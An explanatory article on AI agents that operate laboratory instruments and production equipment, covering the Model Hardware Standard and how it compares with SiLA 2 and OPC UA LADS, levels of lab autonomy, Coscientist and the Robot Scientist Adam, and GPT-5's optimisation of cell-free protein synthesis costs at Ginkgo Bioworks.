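# AI systems controlling laboratory equipment and manufacturing tools: economic and safety implications

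## What it means for an AI agent to act through equipment

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Most agents act only inside computers, where they search the web, edit files or run code. But software also controls much modern equipment, including microscopes, lasers, pipetting robots and production machines, and an agent with access to that software can operate the equipment. It then has physical-world agency, the ability to cause physical effects by commanding equipment, robots or people, without having a body. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, included the ability to control laboratory equipment through a computer in his definition of "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

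### A protein measurement, step by step

The BCA assay is a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. Protein alters the copper in an added reagent, and the altered copper binds to bicinchoninic acid (BCA) to form a purple compound. The compound absorbs light at 562 nanometres, according to Prada's *Protein assay workflow* (2022), so a laboratory can find the protein concentration by measuring the sample's absorbance and comparing it with that of a few samples of known concentration.

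Three machines can do this together. A liquid handler measures small volumes of liquid and moves them between containers, usually with motor-driven pipettes that travel over a table of plastic plates, each with 96 or more small wells. A robot arm carries the plates. A plate reader shines light through each well and measures how much the liquid absorbs. Opentrons, which makes liquid handlers, describes an automated version in which its machine dilutes the samples, adds the reagent, warms the plate at 37°C for 30 minutes and reads the colour. The machine follows a protocol that someone wrote beforehand.

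In 2026 the biotechnology company Genentech had Anthropic's model Claude operate a liquid handler in a pilot of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Anthropic's specification for letting agents discover and operate devices. One task, described in noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of several such pilots, was to find the pipetting speed at which the liquid handler's transfers came closest to those of a human expert on the same plate. Claude planned which speeds to try, then commanded the liquid handler to draw and dispense at one of them, which put a quantity of liquid in a well. Claude used the measured gap between that transfer and the expert's to decide whether to try another speed or stop. It ended at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thick protein solution. Genentech's automation experts thought both values reasonable for that setup, although the match with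 the expert was much looser for the protein (an error of 0.181, against 0.016 for water).

Engineers call a cycle of goal, plan, command, physical effect, measurement and next decision a closed loop, because the results of one action determine the next. The loop at Genentech controlled a single setting. In a self-driving laboratory, it controls the experiments themselves, which software chooses and automated equipment carries out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes this larger cycle, in which the system represents current knowledge, selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol the machines can execute, runs it, analyses the data, updates its model and starts again. King, who has built such laboratories since the 2000s, adds that the work can fail at every handover. A sound experimental design can be translated into the wrong instructions for an instrument,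 or a robot can drop the plate despite receiving the right instruction.

### Three routes to a physical effect

The most orderly way for an agent to control a device is through its programming interface, a set of commands that other software can send to it. Each command names an operation and its settings, such as "set temperature" and a number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, describes this as the most legible way for an agent to act. The receiving software can check who sent a command, reject it if it is malformed, keep a record and return a structured answer. A well-formed command can still be a mistake, such as an order to dispense 100 microlitres into a well with room for 50.

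Plenty of equipment has no such interface, only a program designed for a person at a screen. An agent can operate that program by taking a screenshot, locating the buttons, and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. (Before language models existed, laboratories did something similar with scripts that timed their clicks and keystrokes to keep several programs in step.) This method works with old and proprietary software that nobody will ever rewrite. However, the effect of a click depends on which window is in front and whether a warning has just appeared over the button. Laboratories also combine methods. At Carnegie Mellon University, another of the MHS pilots had to connect three machines. As noze reports, the liquid handler could be controlled only through a Windows scripting system, the robot arm read job files from a folder, and the plate reader had only its on-screen program. Sometimes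 a machine needs a mechanical workaround. At the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026).

An agent can also direct a human worker. Amodei lists this alongside robotics when he imagines AI running experiments "by controlling lab robots or simply telling humans which experiments to run". Many systems also rely on people for the steps that aren't automated. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a chemistry agent, Coscientist, that planned reactions and wrote the code for a liquid handler, while people carried the plates between machines.

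An agent can also hire a stranger to do physical work. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, has a software interface that lets an agent search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence that the task was completed and release the payment. Zhu and Cai cite a count from February 2026 in which 99 of 303 tasks on the site had come in through the channels meant for software. The count covers one site at one moment, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Because such hiring is possible, an agent cut off from every device still has some ability to act in the physical world, as long as it can send messages and spend money.

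### How a physical action differs from a digital one

An agent editing a file can try a change, see the result and undo it within seconds. An agent running equipment usually waits longer for results and can undo less. A plate for a BCA protein assay has to incubate for half an hour, and cell cultures take days. A faster model spends less time thinking between experiments, but the experiments take just as long.

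Each attempt also consumes materials. When the Carnegie Mellon agent ran its first dose-response experiment (a test of how an effect changes with concentration), the top concentration was too high and the readings reached their maximum. The agent noticed the poor fit, discarded the plate and repeated the work on a new one with the top concentration halved. A person would probably have done the same. The failed attempt used up a plate of prepared samples, rather than just the little computing time it would have taken in software.

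Some results of acting through equipment are irreversible. Programmers routinely restore a computer to a saved state after a mistake, but Zhu and Cai observe that matter has no general equivalent, because materials spill, wear and react, and people may be standing in the workspace. King points out that a false sentence from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can break an instrument, waste scarce material or put someone in danger.

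Agents see physical results only through sensors, which give partial, noisy readings and drift out of calibration. This may be the difference that causes them the most trouble. Boiko and colleagues had Coscientist write code for an analysis of caffeine at a remote laboratory, on an instrument that separates a liquid mixture into its components. The code was valid and ran to the end, but the results showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample. No error message would have revealed this, because the software had worked correctly. Genentech's researchers met a related problem when foam in the protein samples disturbed the pipetting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude took the resulting errors for software bugs until the researchers told it otherwise.

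### Degrees of autonomy

Automation alone involves no decision-making. A liquid handler running a stored protocol will repeat it regardless of earlier results. Autonomy depends on how much of the decision-making software does and who supervises it as it decides.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) assigns its lowest level to systems that only suggest a procedure, while a human selects and carries out every action. The second level is for systems that can call other programs and databases but move nothing physical. To be placed higher, a system must demonstrate authority to act, use of feedback, recovery from faults and operation within constraints, however fluent its plans are.

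At higher levels of autonomy, the agent makes choices within limits set by people, and the machines carry them out. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent searched for the best oxidant for a chemical reaction and the best amount to use. It decided which samples to measure next, interpreted the readings and flagged samples that had failed to transfer. It could not access the instrument directly or change its own limits. Laboratory software checked and logged each request, and nothing ran until a researcher approved and started the campaign. A separate analysis of the data reproduced the agent's ranking of the oxidants, so the restrictions did not prevent a correct answer in this one screen.

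The most autonomous agents run unattended. The A-Lab runs through the night, mixing powders, baking them and examining the products with X-rays, and each result informs the next experiment.

Researchers have borrowed the numbered levels of self-driving cars to describe this range, but they rate the same system differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) puts the A-Lab at level four of five. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at level five, on the grounds that its scientific loop operates entirely without human supervision. The A-Lab seems to belong at level three on King's proposed scale of zero to five, which covers systems that select and run experiments within a question people have defined. King reserves level five for systems that identify important scientific problems by themselves.

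The phrase "without human supervision" seems too strong. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also still set the direction of the research.

Part of the disagreement over how autonomous these systems are comes from combining several questions into one number. Zhu and Cai recommend answering them separately: who chooses the goal, who converts it into actions, what the physical controller can do, which limits hold outside the model, how success is measured, and who is responsible for unexpected consequences. It is hard to say whether a system that invents new experiments but needs a person to carry every plate is more autonomous than one that runs day and night on a fixed protocol, and for most purposes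 there is no need to decide.

A higher level of autonomy is not always the goal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* argues that full autonomy is an unacceptable risk at large national facilities shared by many research groups, because failures there cost so much and experiments vary so widely between users.

### From laboratory robots to language models

Machines handled laboratory samples long before they made any decisions. In the early 1980s, the Japanese physician Masahide Sasaki opened what historians of the field regard as the first fully automated laboratory. Drug companies then built robotic cells to test large libraries of compounds, which is how automation entered biomedical research on a large scale, according to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. These systems only followed their protocols. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first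 AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

The Robot Scientist "Adam" joined the two lines of work. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes an enclosure in which three robot arms served liquid handlers, incubators, plate readers, a centrifuge and a freezer. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes produced them, and Adam looked for those genes. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes in other organisms to propose candidates. It then worked out which nutrients should change the growth of a strain lacking each gene, grew the strains and compared the growth curves. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days, and its designers intended people only to restock the strains and supplies.

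Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Its makers then checked three of the conclusions with manual experiments and found support for six more in the existing literature. They also report that Adam wrongly concluded that one gene produced a particular enzyme. The gene was already known to help regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth curves. Adam's model didn't include that type of regulation, so running more experiments could not have led it to consider this explanation.

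Cloud laboratories are automated laboratories whose customers order experiments remotely through software. Transcriptic started one in 2012, and Emerald Cloud Lab followed in 2014. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* points out that such a laboratory carries out instructions from a human, whereas Adam also chose the hypotheses and designed the tests. But because the orders arrive over a network, a program can also send them.

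Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2023, was an early case of a language model controlling laboratory equipment. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as planner and had four commands: search the web, run Python code, consult equipment documentation, and carry out an experiment. The researchers gave it a liquid handler, a plate of reagents and a request for two well-known carbon-coupling reactions. It looked up the conditions, picked suitable reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the program. The program used the wrong name for a function of the heater-shaker, a module that warms and shakes the plate. The module was released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the name and ran the program, and chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions.

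The researchers say that no human made decisions in that experiment. In a simpler test, Coscientist had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and it needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light. Zhu and Cai add that a few demonstrations like these cannot show how often rare accidents would happen. Even so, Coscientist was a large change from Adam. Adam's builders had encoded one field of biology in logic, and Adam could work on nothing else. Coscientist took requests in ordinary English and learned to use an unfamiliar device from its manual.

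The scale has grown since. In 2026, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to its robotic laboratory. The system carried out more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds, according to Scientific American.

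## How an agent connects to instruments and machines

Before the A-Lab or Coscientist could run an experiment, someone had to connect software to each machine. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for linking agents to instruments, reports that the A-Lab's control software manages 28 devices of 16 types and that engineers wrote the adapters by hand. Such work takes specialists weeks or months, and a laboratory may have to do more of it whenever it buys a machine. MHS is one attempt to shorten this work. Two older standards, SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS, already do much of what MHS does.

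### Why equipment is hard to connect

Laboratory suppliers make plastic plates with a standard base of 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres, so one company's robot arm can put them into another company's plate reader. The commands that machines accept are much less uniform. One heater may expect a line of text over a serial cable and another a web request, and the two may use different names, units and fault codes for the same things. An engineer has to learn these details for each machine and write software that hides them.

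If each of *n* control programs needs its own link to each of *m* instruments, engineers have to write *n* × *m* links. With a shared interface, each program and each instrument needs only one link, for a total of *n* + *m*. For 5 programs and 20 instruments, that is 25 links instead of 100. This reduces the work only if manufacturers and laboratories adopt the same interface, and many manufacturers sell proprietary software. Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's science partnerships, called such software "very brittle" in an interview for *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026).

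When a machine can be controlled only through an on-screen program, an agent can often use the operating system's accessibility functions, which were made for screen readers and similar aids. These functions list the buttons and fields in a window by name, so the agent can press "Start" without finding it in a screenshot. This is more reliable than clicking on a position in the image. *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open system for agents that use computers, supports both methods. The model writes a short Python program, and a driver (software that translates general commands into ones for a particular device or system) turns each request into an accessibility action or a click at a set of coordinates. The program can also include checks, such as whether a window has opened before the next click. Older instrument software often draws its buttons as plain pictures, so the agent has to click at coordinates.

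Other machines are designed to be operated by hand, so an agent cannot use them through a software interface alone. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, had an agent-controlled robot arm load plates into one such machine, a chromatography instrument. The robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull a drawer straight out, work out how far the drawer had opened and then set the plate down to within a millimetre.

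Even a good interface leaves out some knowledge about the machine. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely but may appear nowhere in its code. Such facts are usually in a paper manual, a file on one person's computer or the operator's memory. Bai and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated laboratories, where adding a new procedure often depends on tacit knowledge that is hard to preserve or pass on.

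### The Model Hardware Standard, piece by piece

MHS grew out of work at the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist there, had found a way to keep the state of a whole microscope setup in one shared place in computer memory. He and Alek Kemeny of Anthropic developed the idea into a specification, according to elmerdata's blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*. Anthropic opened it to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

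The central piece of MHS is a standardised driver. Each device still needs its own driver to produce the commands its manufacturer chose, but every driver gives the agent the same interface. The agent sends a "read" to get a quantity, such as the current temperature, or a "write" to change one, such as the target temperature.

As elmerdata points out, a "read" can trigger a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen to light, so the labels "read" and "write" don't separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

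The driver also lets agents and other devices on the network find the device and learn what it is. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation software company, used this in its pilot. Its protocols can call for five minutes in a centrifuge at 15,000 revolutions per minute without specifying which one. The software looks for a suitable centrifuge on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's settings, noze reports.

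An agent that can find and control a machine may still need a person to bring the sample to it. Anthropic describes a Tetsuwan run in which the agent located a centrifuge and sent it commands. According to Tetsuwan, as relayed by elmerdata, the system also had to message a person to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back.

The driver stores knowledge from manuals and from people who know the equipment in tags, which are notes in ordinary language. The user can write the tags directly or let an agent write them after an interview about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent that has never used the device reads this file first.

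The file does not necessarily give the agent everything it needs to know to operate the device, although Anthropic says it does. Zhu and Cai argue that a driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. For example, if nobody specifies that a lid must be shut before the motor starts, the file will omit that requirement.

The agent can then control the device in three ways. It can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to reach outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer puts a resource behind a small program called a server, which any AI application that follows the protocol can connect to. The agent can also type text commands into a terminal, as a programmer would. Or it can write a code file that chains together commands for several devices and runs without the model.

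Code files suit long runs and operations that are too fast for a model to control step by step. For example, the quantum computing company QuEra used a code file to recover a laser's frequency within seconds.

### A heated shaker, from description to reading

Suppose a laboratory has a heated shaker with a serial port and a manual that lists its text commands, like the shaker in the Coscientist experiment. The names and numbers in this example are invented because Anthropic has not published the format of its reference files, but the order of events follows Anthropic's description.

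First, an engineer, or an agent that has read the manual, writes the driver. It links the word "temperature" to the text command that makes this shaker report its temperature, and does the same for the other quantities. The owner then adds tags. The heater needs about six minutes to get from room temperature to 37°C. A full plate starts to splash above 800 revolutions per minute. Nothing in the laboratory should go above 70°C. From these the driver generates a reference file with contents like these:

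| Quantity | What the agent can do | Unit | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Read | °C | None |
| Target temperature | Read and write | °C | 20 to 70 |
| Speed | Read | rpm | None |
| Target speed | Read and write | rpm | 0 to 1,000 |
| Notes | Read | Text | Six minutes to reach 37°C; full plates splash above 800 rpm |

To keep a protein assay at 37°C for half an hour, an agent searches the network, finds the shaker, reads the file and sends a write command that sets the target temperature to 37. The driver checks that 37 is between 20 and 70, converts the command into the manufacturer's text and sends it down the cable. The shaker acknowledges it, and the driver reports success.

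"Success" means only that the shaker accepted the target, and the plate is still cold at this point. The agent sends a read command for the temperature and gets 22.4°C. Without the note about six minutes, it might conclude that the heater had failed. Instead it waits, reads again, gets 36.9°C and starts timing the half hour.

The driver would have rejected a request for 95°C. It would have passed on a request for 900 revolutions per minute, which is below the enforced limit, and the plate would have splashed unless the agent had taken the note into account. Unlike the note, a limit in the driver works even when the agent reasons badly. Other relevant facts may not be written down at all. For example, the sensor in a shaker like this usually measures the temperature of the metal block under the plate, and the liquid in the wells warms up later.

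### SiLA 2 and LADS

SiLA 2 is an open standard for connecting laboratory instruments that has existed since 2018. Its maintainers publish software in Python, Java and three other languages. An instrument maker describes each function in a formal language that specifies the commands, the type of data each one takes and the values that other software can monitor. Scheduling software can find a new instrument on the network without manual set-up, list its commands, start a long operation and follow its progress. A SiLA 2 version of the shaker might offer a "set temperature" command that takes a number and reports the temperature as it rises.

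The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) is newer. SLAS's *OPC UA LADS* dates its release to January 2024 and notes that adoption is free. LADS extends OPC UA, a set of standards that factories use to exchange data between machines. According to the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*, LADS describes a device in two ways. A hardware view lists its parts, with their nameplates, maintenance and calibration. A functional view covers its sensors, controllers, stored programs, results and current state, such as running or stopped.

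In LADS, the shaker's heater would be an "analogue control function". The OPC Foundation's *AnalogControlFunctionType ObjectType Definition* requires such a function to have a current value and a target value. An agent would set the target value to 37 and read the current value, almost exactly as it would with MHS.

| | MHS | SiLA 2 | OPC UA LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Quantities to read and set, limits, notes in ordinary language | Commands, data types, live values | Parts, functions, programs, results, states |
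| Intended client | AI agents | Scheduling and workflow software | Laboratory and factory software |
| Physical limits | In the reference file | None per command, according to Zhu and colleagues | A range for each analogue value |
| Reserving a device | Not in Anthropic's description | A lock feature | Locks from the OPC UA device model |
| Client that chooses actions at run time | Main purpose | Can look up commands, but gets little guidance | Can look up functions and states, but gets little guidance |

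In LADS, when a client raises or lowers a target by some amount, the result has to stay within the permitted range, according to the OPC Foundation's *AnalogControlFunctionWithRelativeTargetValueType Definition*. But OPC Labs' *OPC Studio User's Guide and Reference* defines that range as the values likely in normal operation, and suggests using it to scale a bar graph. Beckhoff's OPC UA software lets the programmer choose what happens when a client writes a value beyond the range, according to its *AnalogItemType* documentation. The same range could therefore be an enforced limit on one shaker and only a guide on another, and the agent would have to find out which.

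Zhu, Gao and colleagues propose a much fuller description than any of these. Their sample entry for an X-ray instrument gives the permitted scan angles (5 to 120 degrees), the maximum power (2.2 kilowatts), the interlocks on the shutter and door, a hazard class, the last calibration date and whether the operation is reversible. The design has not yet been implemented or tested.

Two agents that share a machine need a way to reserve it. If one sets a shaker to 37°C and the other sets it to 60°C a minute later, the first agent's samples are ruined even though both commands were valid. Zhu, Gao and colleagues claim that SiLA 2 has no concept of exclusive reservation, but this appears to be wrong. SiLA's *WIP: LockController example* (2021), a proposed addition to its Python software, was meant to demonstrate a feature for locking a device. Zhu, Gao and colleagues are promoting a rival protocol,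 so their claim that SiLA 2 cannot express physical limits also deserves some caution.

OPC UA also has locks. While one program holds a lock, the device should reject changes from any other program, though other programs can normally still read the device's values, according to the OPC Foundation's *Locking model*. The lock expires if the program holding it stops communicating, so a crashed program doesn't block the machine forever. LADS devices build on the general device model that includes this locking, as the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA ObjectTypes* shows, but OPC UA doesn't require every product to support every function.

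The standards are hardest to compare for a client that decides what to do as it goes. Both older standards were developed around workflow software, which can branch when a measurement comes out high or low. But elmerdata notes that such software works from a set of actions that someone fixed before the run. An agent can use the two standards differently. It can look up what a device offers, and LADS requires a device's functions to list the transitions available to them. But the agent mostly won't find an explanation of when to use a command or what tends to go wrong.

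LADS also doesn't yet cover samples and consumables, so an agent could learn that the shaker is running without learning what is in it. The OPC Foundation's *Scope* mentions them as a possible topic for a later part.

### How long the connections took

Anthropic says that integration typically takes weeks or months and that MHS reduces it to hours or minutes. Figures from three of the company's partners allow a rough check.

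The Carnegie Mellon team had the most awkward equipment, with mismatched machines and several cameras spread over three computers. Connecting it all took about eight hours, while a vendor typically needs several weeks for such a set-up. In noze's retelling, the eight hours covered the drivers and the software that coordinates them. In elmerdata's retelling, they also included running the equipment until it produced a complete dilution curve. Eight hours is impressive either way, but nobody timed a vendor connecting these particular machines.

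Anthropic says that MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. The Carnegie Mellon team's plate reader had none, but the team worked around this by automating the reader's on-screen program.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write their drivers. Song's earlier attempts at automation had taken weeks before being abandoned. Those attempts are a better baseline in one respect, because they come from the same laboratory. However, AI models had improved in the meantime and Song had presumably learned from the failures, so MHS may not account for the whole speedup.

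Before the Janelia pilot, Virginie Ruetten ran her microscope with seven programs from different vendors, which she had to launch in a fixed order. Her new setup keeps a shared dictionary in memory that pairs the name of each quantity with its current value. Any program can connect to the dictionary and read from it, so a new camera only has to connect to the dictionary rather than to every other program. Adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes.

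Carnegie Mellon's experience gives some support to the claim of "hours", but Washington needed days for its six instruments. The figure of "minutes" from Janelia is for adding a device to a system already running. Partners that Anthropic had chosen for early access reported all of these figures themselves, and a laboratory that tried MHS and gave up would have had less reason to write about it. The financial value of the faster work depends on how often a laboratory changes its equipment, which is discussed later with costs.

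### Whether MHS adds much

Even if all these times are accurate, the standard may not be the reason for them. Bast told Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, that an agent speeds up the setup. If Claude wrote much of the driver software, it might have done the same job almost as quickly with SiLA 2 or with no standard.

*HERA* (2026) describes a setup that does most of what MHS is meant to do, using text files and mostly existing software. Agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code measured quantum devices inside a cryostat, a chamber that keeps them extremely cold. Each agent worked from three plain-language documents. One described the cryostat and its instruments, another described the wiring and safety limits of the device being measured, and the third gave the goal and the permitted operations. The agents sent commands through QCoDeS, an existing library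 of instrument drivers, and the team wrote drivers for the instruments it didn't cover.

The system in *Self-Building Labs* started from photographs of the laboratory, the names of the devices and whatever interfaces they already had. Before synthesizing quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), it used read-only requests to check which pipettes and tips were installed on an Opentrons liquid handler. It then wrote a protocol of 236 commands, tested it in a simulator and checked each action against the machine's published list of valid commands. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan.

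Drivers are also becoming easier to write. *DS2Agent* (2026) uses agents to turn manufacturers' datasheets into linked descriptions and drivers. When a real device is present, the system also compares its measurements with the datasheet and records the differences. In tests on ten devices for electronic circuit boards, the method reduced the text the model processed per driver by 72.9%. These devices are simpler than most laboratory instruments, but if the method also works for larger machines, hand-written adapters and the lack of a standard will become smaller obstacles.

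The case for MHS depends on its use across many laboratories. The *HERA* team wrote its documents for its own equipment, and a second laboratory with the same instruments would have to write them again or know whom to ask for them. With a common format, the manufacturer could write most of the description once and ship it with the machine. Kemeny told Forlini that the aim is for devices to work with an agent "out of the box". The liquid-handler maker Tecan is adding MHS support to one of its product lines, and Universal Robots plans to add it to its robots. MBF Bioscience is building an MHS driver for ScanImage, a program that runs microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories.

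Experience with the older standards also suggests that they leave some integration problems unsolved. A search for new laser materials linked laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka through software that uses the SiLA 2 standard to control devices. Zhu, Gao and colleagues report that the project still needed custom integration work that would not carry over to another laboratory or instrument.

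MHS puts both the plain-language description and the enforced limits in the driver. Noze considers this the real difference from SiLA 2 and OPC UA, which were designed to let machines exchange data. The difference is modest, and a laboratory can use MHS alongside them. For example, an MHS driver for a LADS shaker could pass reads and writes through to the current and target values and add the notes that LADS lacks. Some knowledge will stay local under any standard, because no manufacturer knows how a particular laboratory has wired its samples.

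Determining how much MHS contributes would require connecting the same instruments to the same AI model twice, once through MHS and once through an existing standard. None of the published pilots made this comparison, and Elmerdata found no evidence that MHS has an advantage over the existing standards.

### What Anthropic has yet to publish

Outsiders cannot easily run that comparison because they don't have the specification. On 29 August 2026, two days after the announcement, noze found no public text of the standard, licence or official code repository. Unofficial projects were already on GitHub, including one openly described as waiting for the real specification. Anthropic plans to make MHS open source after the preview, along with guidance on using it safely, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

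The standard also lacks a conformance test and a security model. A conformance test would check whether a driver does what the standard requires, including refusing commands beyond its limits. Until there is one, a laboratory that buys an "MHS-compatible" shaker has to rely on the manufacturer's word or test the limits itself. A security model would set out who may send commands to a device, how the device verifies the sender and what happens when someone withdraws an agent's access. OPC UA already has a published security model and divides its functions into units that can be tested and certified.

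## How an agent turns a goal into machine actions

An agent connected to a machine has a set of commands but still has to work out which ones to send. It can decide at run time, reading each result and choosing the next action until the job is done. Alternatively, it can experiment with the equipment until it finds a procedure that works, then write that procedure as a deterministic script, a program that gives the same output for the same input. The script can then do the job without an AI model.

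While Anthropic was testing MHS, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and used a camera to see how the beam had moved, to learn what each adjustment did. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

The script is faster because a language model needs seconds to choose an action, or minutes if it reasons at length, while an ordinary program can react within milliseconds. The script is also cheaper to run, since every decision by a model uses paid computing time. If the agent costs *a* per job and developing the script costs *D*, the script becomes cheaper after about *D*/*a* jobs. Developing a script therefore saves money for a fault that recurs for years, but not for an experiment that nobody will repeat.

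A script's commands are more predictable than an agent's, but their physical effects may still vary. Engineers can read a script line by line, and it stays as it was when they tested it. A model can respond differently to the same readings, and its supplier may replace it with a new version. However, a worn pump moves less liquid on the same command, and a script with no branch for that case will continue anyway, while an agent might detect the problem.

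### GPT-5 at Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI's GPT-5 made its decisions at run time in the Ginkgo Bioworks project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked it to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, biochemists break open bacteria, keep the extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery, and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts, buffers and a source of energy. Researchers use the method to make trial quantities of proteins quickly. The ingredients affect one another, so adjusting one at a time is a poor way to find the cheapest mixture.

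The test protein glows green, and the brightness of the glow shows how much of it a well contains. GPT-5's task was to minimise the total cost of the mixture per gram of this protein.

GPT-5 wrote each design as a data file for one 384-well plate, listing the volume of every reagent in every mixture. A plate held 78 mixtures, each in four wells, and the remaining wells were for controls and known quantities of the protein. The researchers had written a checking program with Pydantic, an open-source Python library that tests whether data fit a stated form. The program checked the layout, the controls, the number of repeats, whether Ginkgo had the reagents, and whether the volumes were within the permitted range. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed.

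Other software turned each accepted file into instructions for Ginkgo's machines. Robot arms and a track carried the plate between instruments. One instrument used sound waves to eject droplets of reagent into the wells. The reactions usually stood for 20 hours at 30°C before a plate reader measured the glow. GPT-5 received the protein yields in another data file, analysed them, wrote an entry in a laboratory notebook and designed more plates.

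GPT-5 controlled only part of this sequence. In each 20-microlitre reaction, fixed amounts of a standard buffer, the DNA and the cell extract took up 9 microlitres, and GPT-5 chose what went into the other 11. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that moved plates and liquids, because they wanted the model to explore the chemistry instead of debugging robot instructions. GPT-5 decided at run time what to test, and these deterministic programs carried out the tests.

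### What GPT-5 did and what people changed

The work took six months and six rounds, numbered from 0 in the paper. GPT-5 designed the first plates from what it had learned in training, without any experimental data. In later rounds it could build on earlier results, but people were also improving the ingredients and giving it more information.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | Main changes by people |
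|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reworked reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | None reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began buying reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better cell extract, a rival group's paper, internet access, analysis software, fuller data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | None reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

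The lowest cost per gram fell in every round, and fell sharply in round 3. The rival paper, by Olsen and colleagues, described the best mixture then known, and GPT-5 received it at the same time as the new DNA template, the better extract and the new software. Smith and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to all of these together. Separating their effects would have required extra plates on which, for example, GPT-5 had the better extract but not the paper.

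The best evidence for the model's own contribution comes from before round 3. GPT-5 had identified nucleotide triphosphates, the building blocks of RNA, as a large part of the cost and suggested making them inside the reaction from cheaper ingredients, including nucleotide monophosphates and the sugar ribose. Olsen and colleagues had relied on both ingredients to cut their own costs, but GPT-5 had not yet seen their paper. It may have drawn the idea from older literature, but choosing the right existing idea is still useful.

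Ginkgo's staff also acted on GPT-5's notes. In round 0, GPT-5 flagged that wells with the same mixture gave very different yields, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average on some plates. The staff diluted some reagents so that the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others so that they would stay dissolved. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

GPT-5's explanations for why its mixtures worked are less certain than the yields. In round 5, for example, reactions containing the compound spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising DNA and RNA and helping the machinery that builds proteins. But GPT-5 also chose which mixtures received spermidine, and may have added it to mixtures that were better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such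 explanations plausible but in need of further experiments.

### How much cheaper the protein became

The cheapest mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 for the mixture in Olsen's paper. It also yielded 27% more protein, at 3.04 grams per litre against 2.39. A litre of the new mixture therefore cost about $1,280, compared with about $1,670 for the old one, so the saving per gram came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher yield.

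GPT-5 was not responsible for all of it. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, which was 30% extract. Ginkgo's standard procedure used 25% extract and about two-fifths less DNA, whatever else GPT-5 put in the well. A rough calculation from the paper's figures attributes between two-fifths and half of the total saving to these smaller amounts. GPT-5's achievement was to get more protein out of less extract, with help from the better extract. (Smith and colleagues priced the improved extract the same as Olsen's, so any extra cost of preparing it is missing from the $422.)

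The comparison with Olsen is also weak because Smith and colleagues took the $698 and the 2.39 grams from Olsen's published results instead of making that mixture alongside their own, so differences in equipment or technique could explain part of the gap. To match Olsen's method, they measured their own main figures in small tubes filled by hand. Oxygen probably reaches the reaction more easily in these tubes than in the 384-well plates first used to test GPT-5's designs. In the plates, the $422 mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, slightly above an estimated 0.25 for Olsen's. Another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though with large variation between wells, and cost $430 per gram in the tubes.

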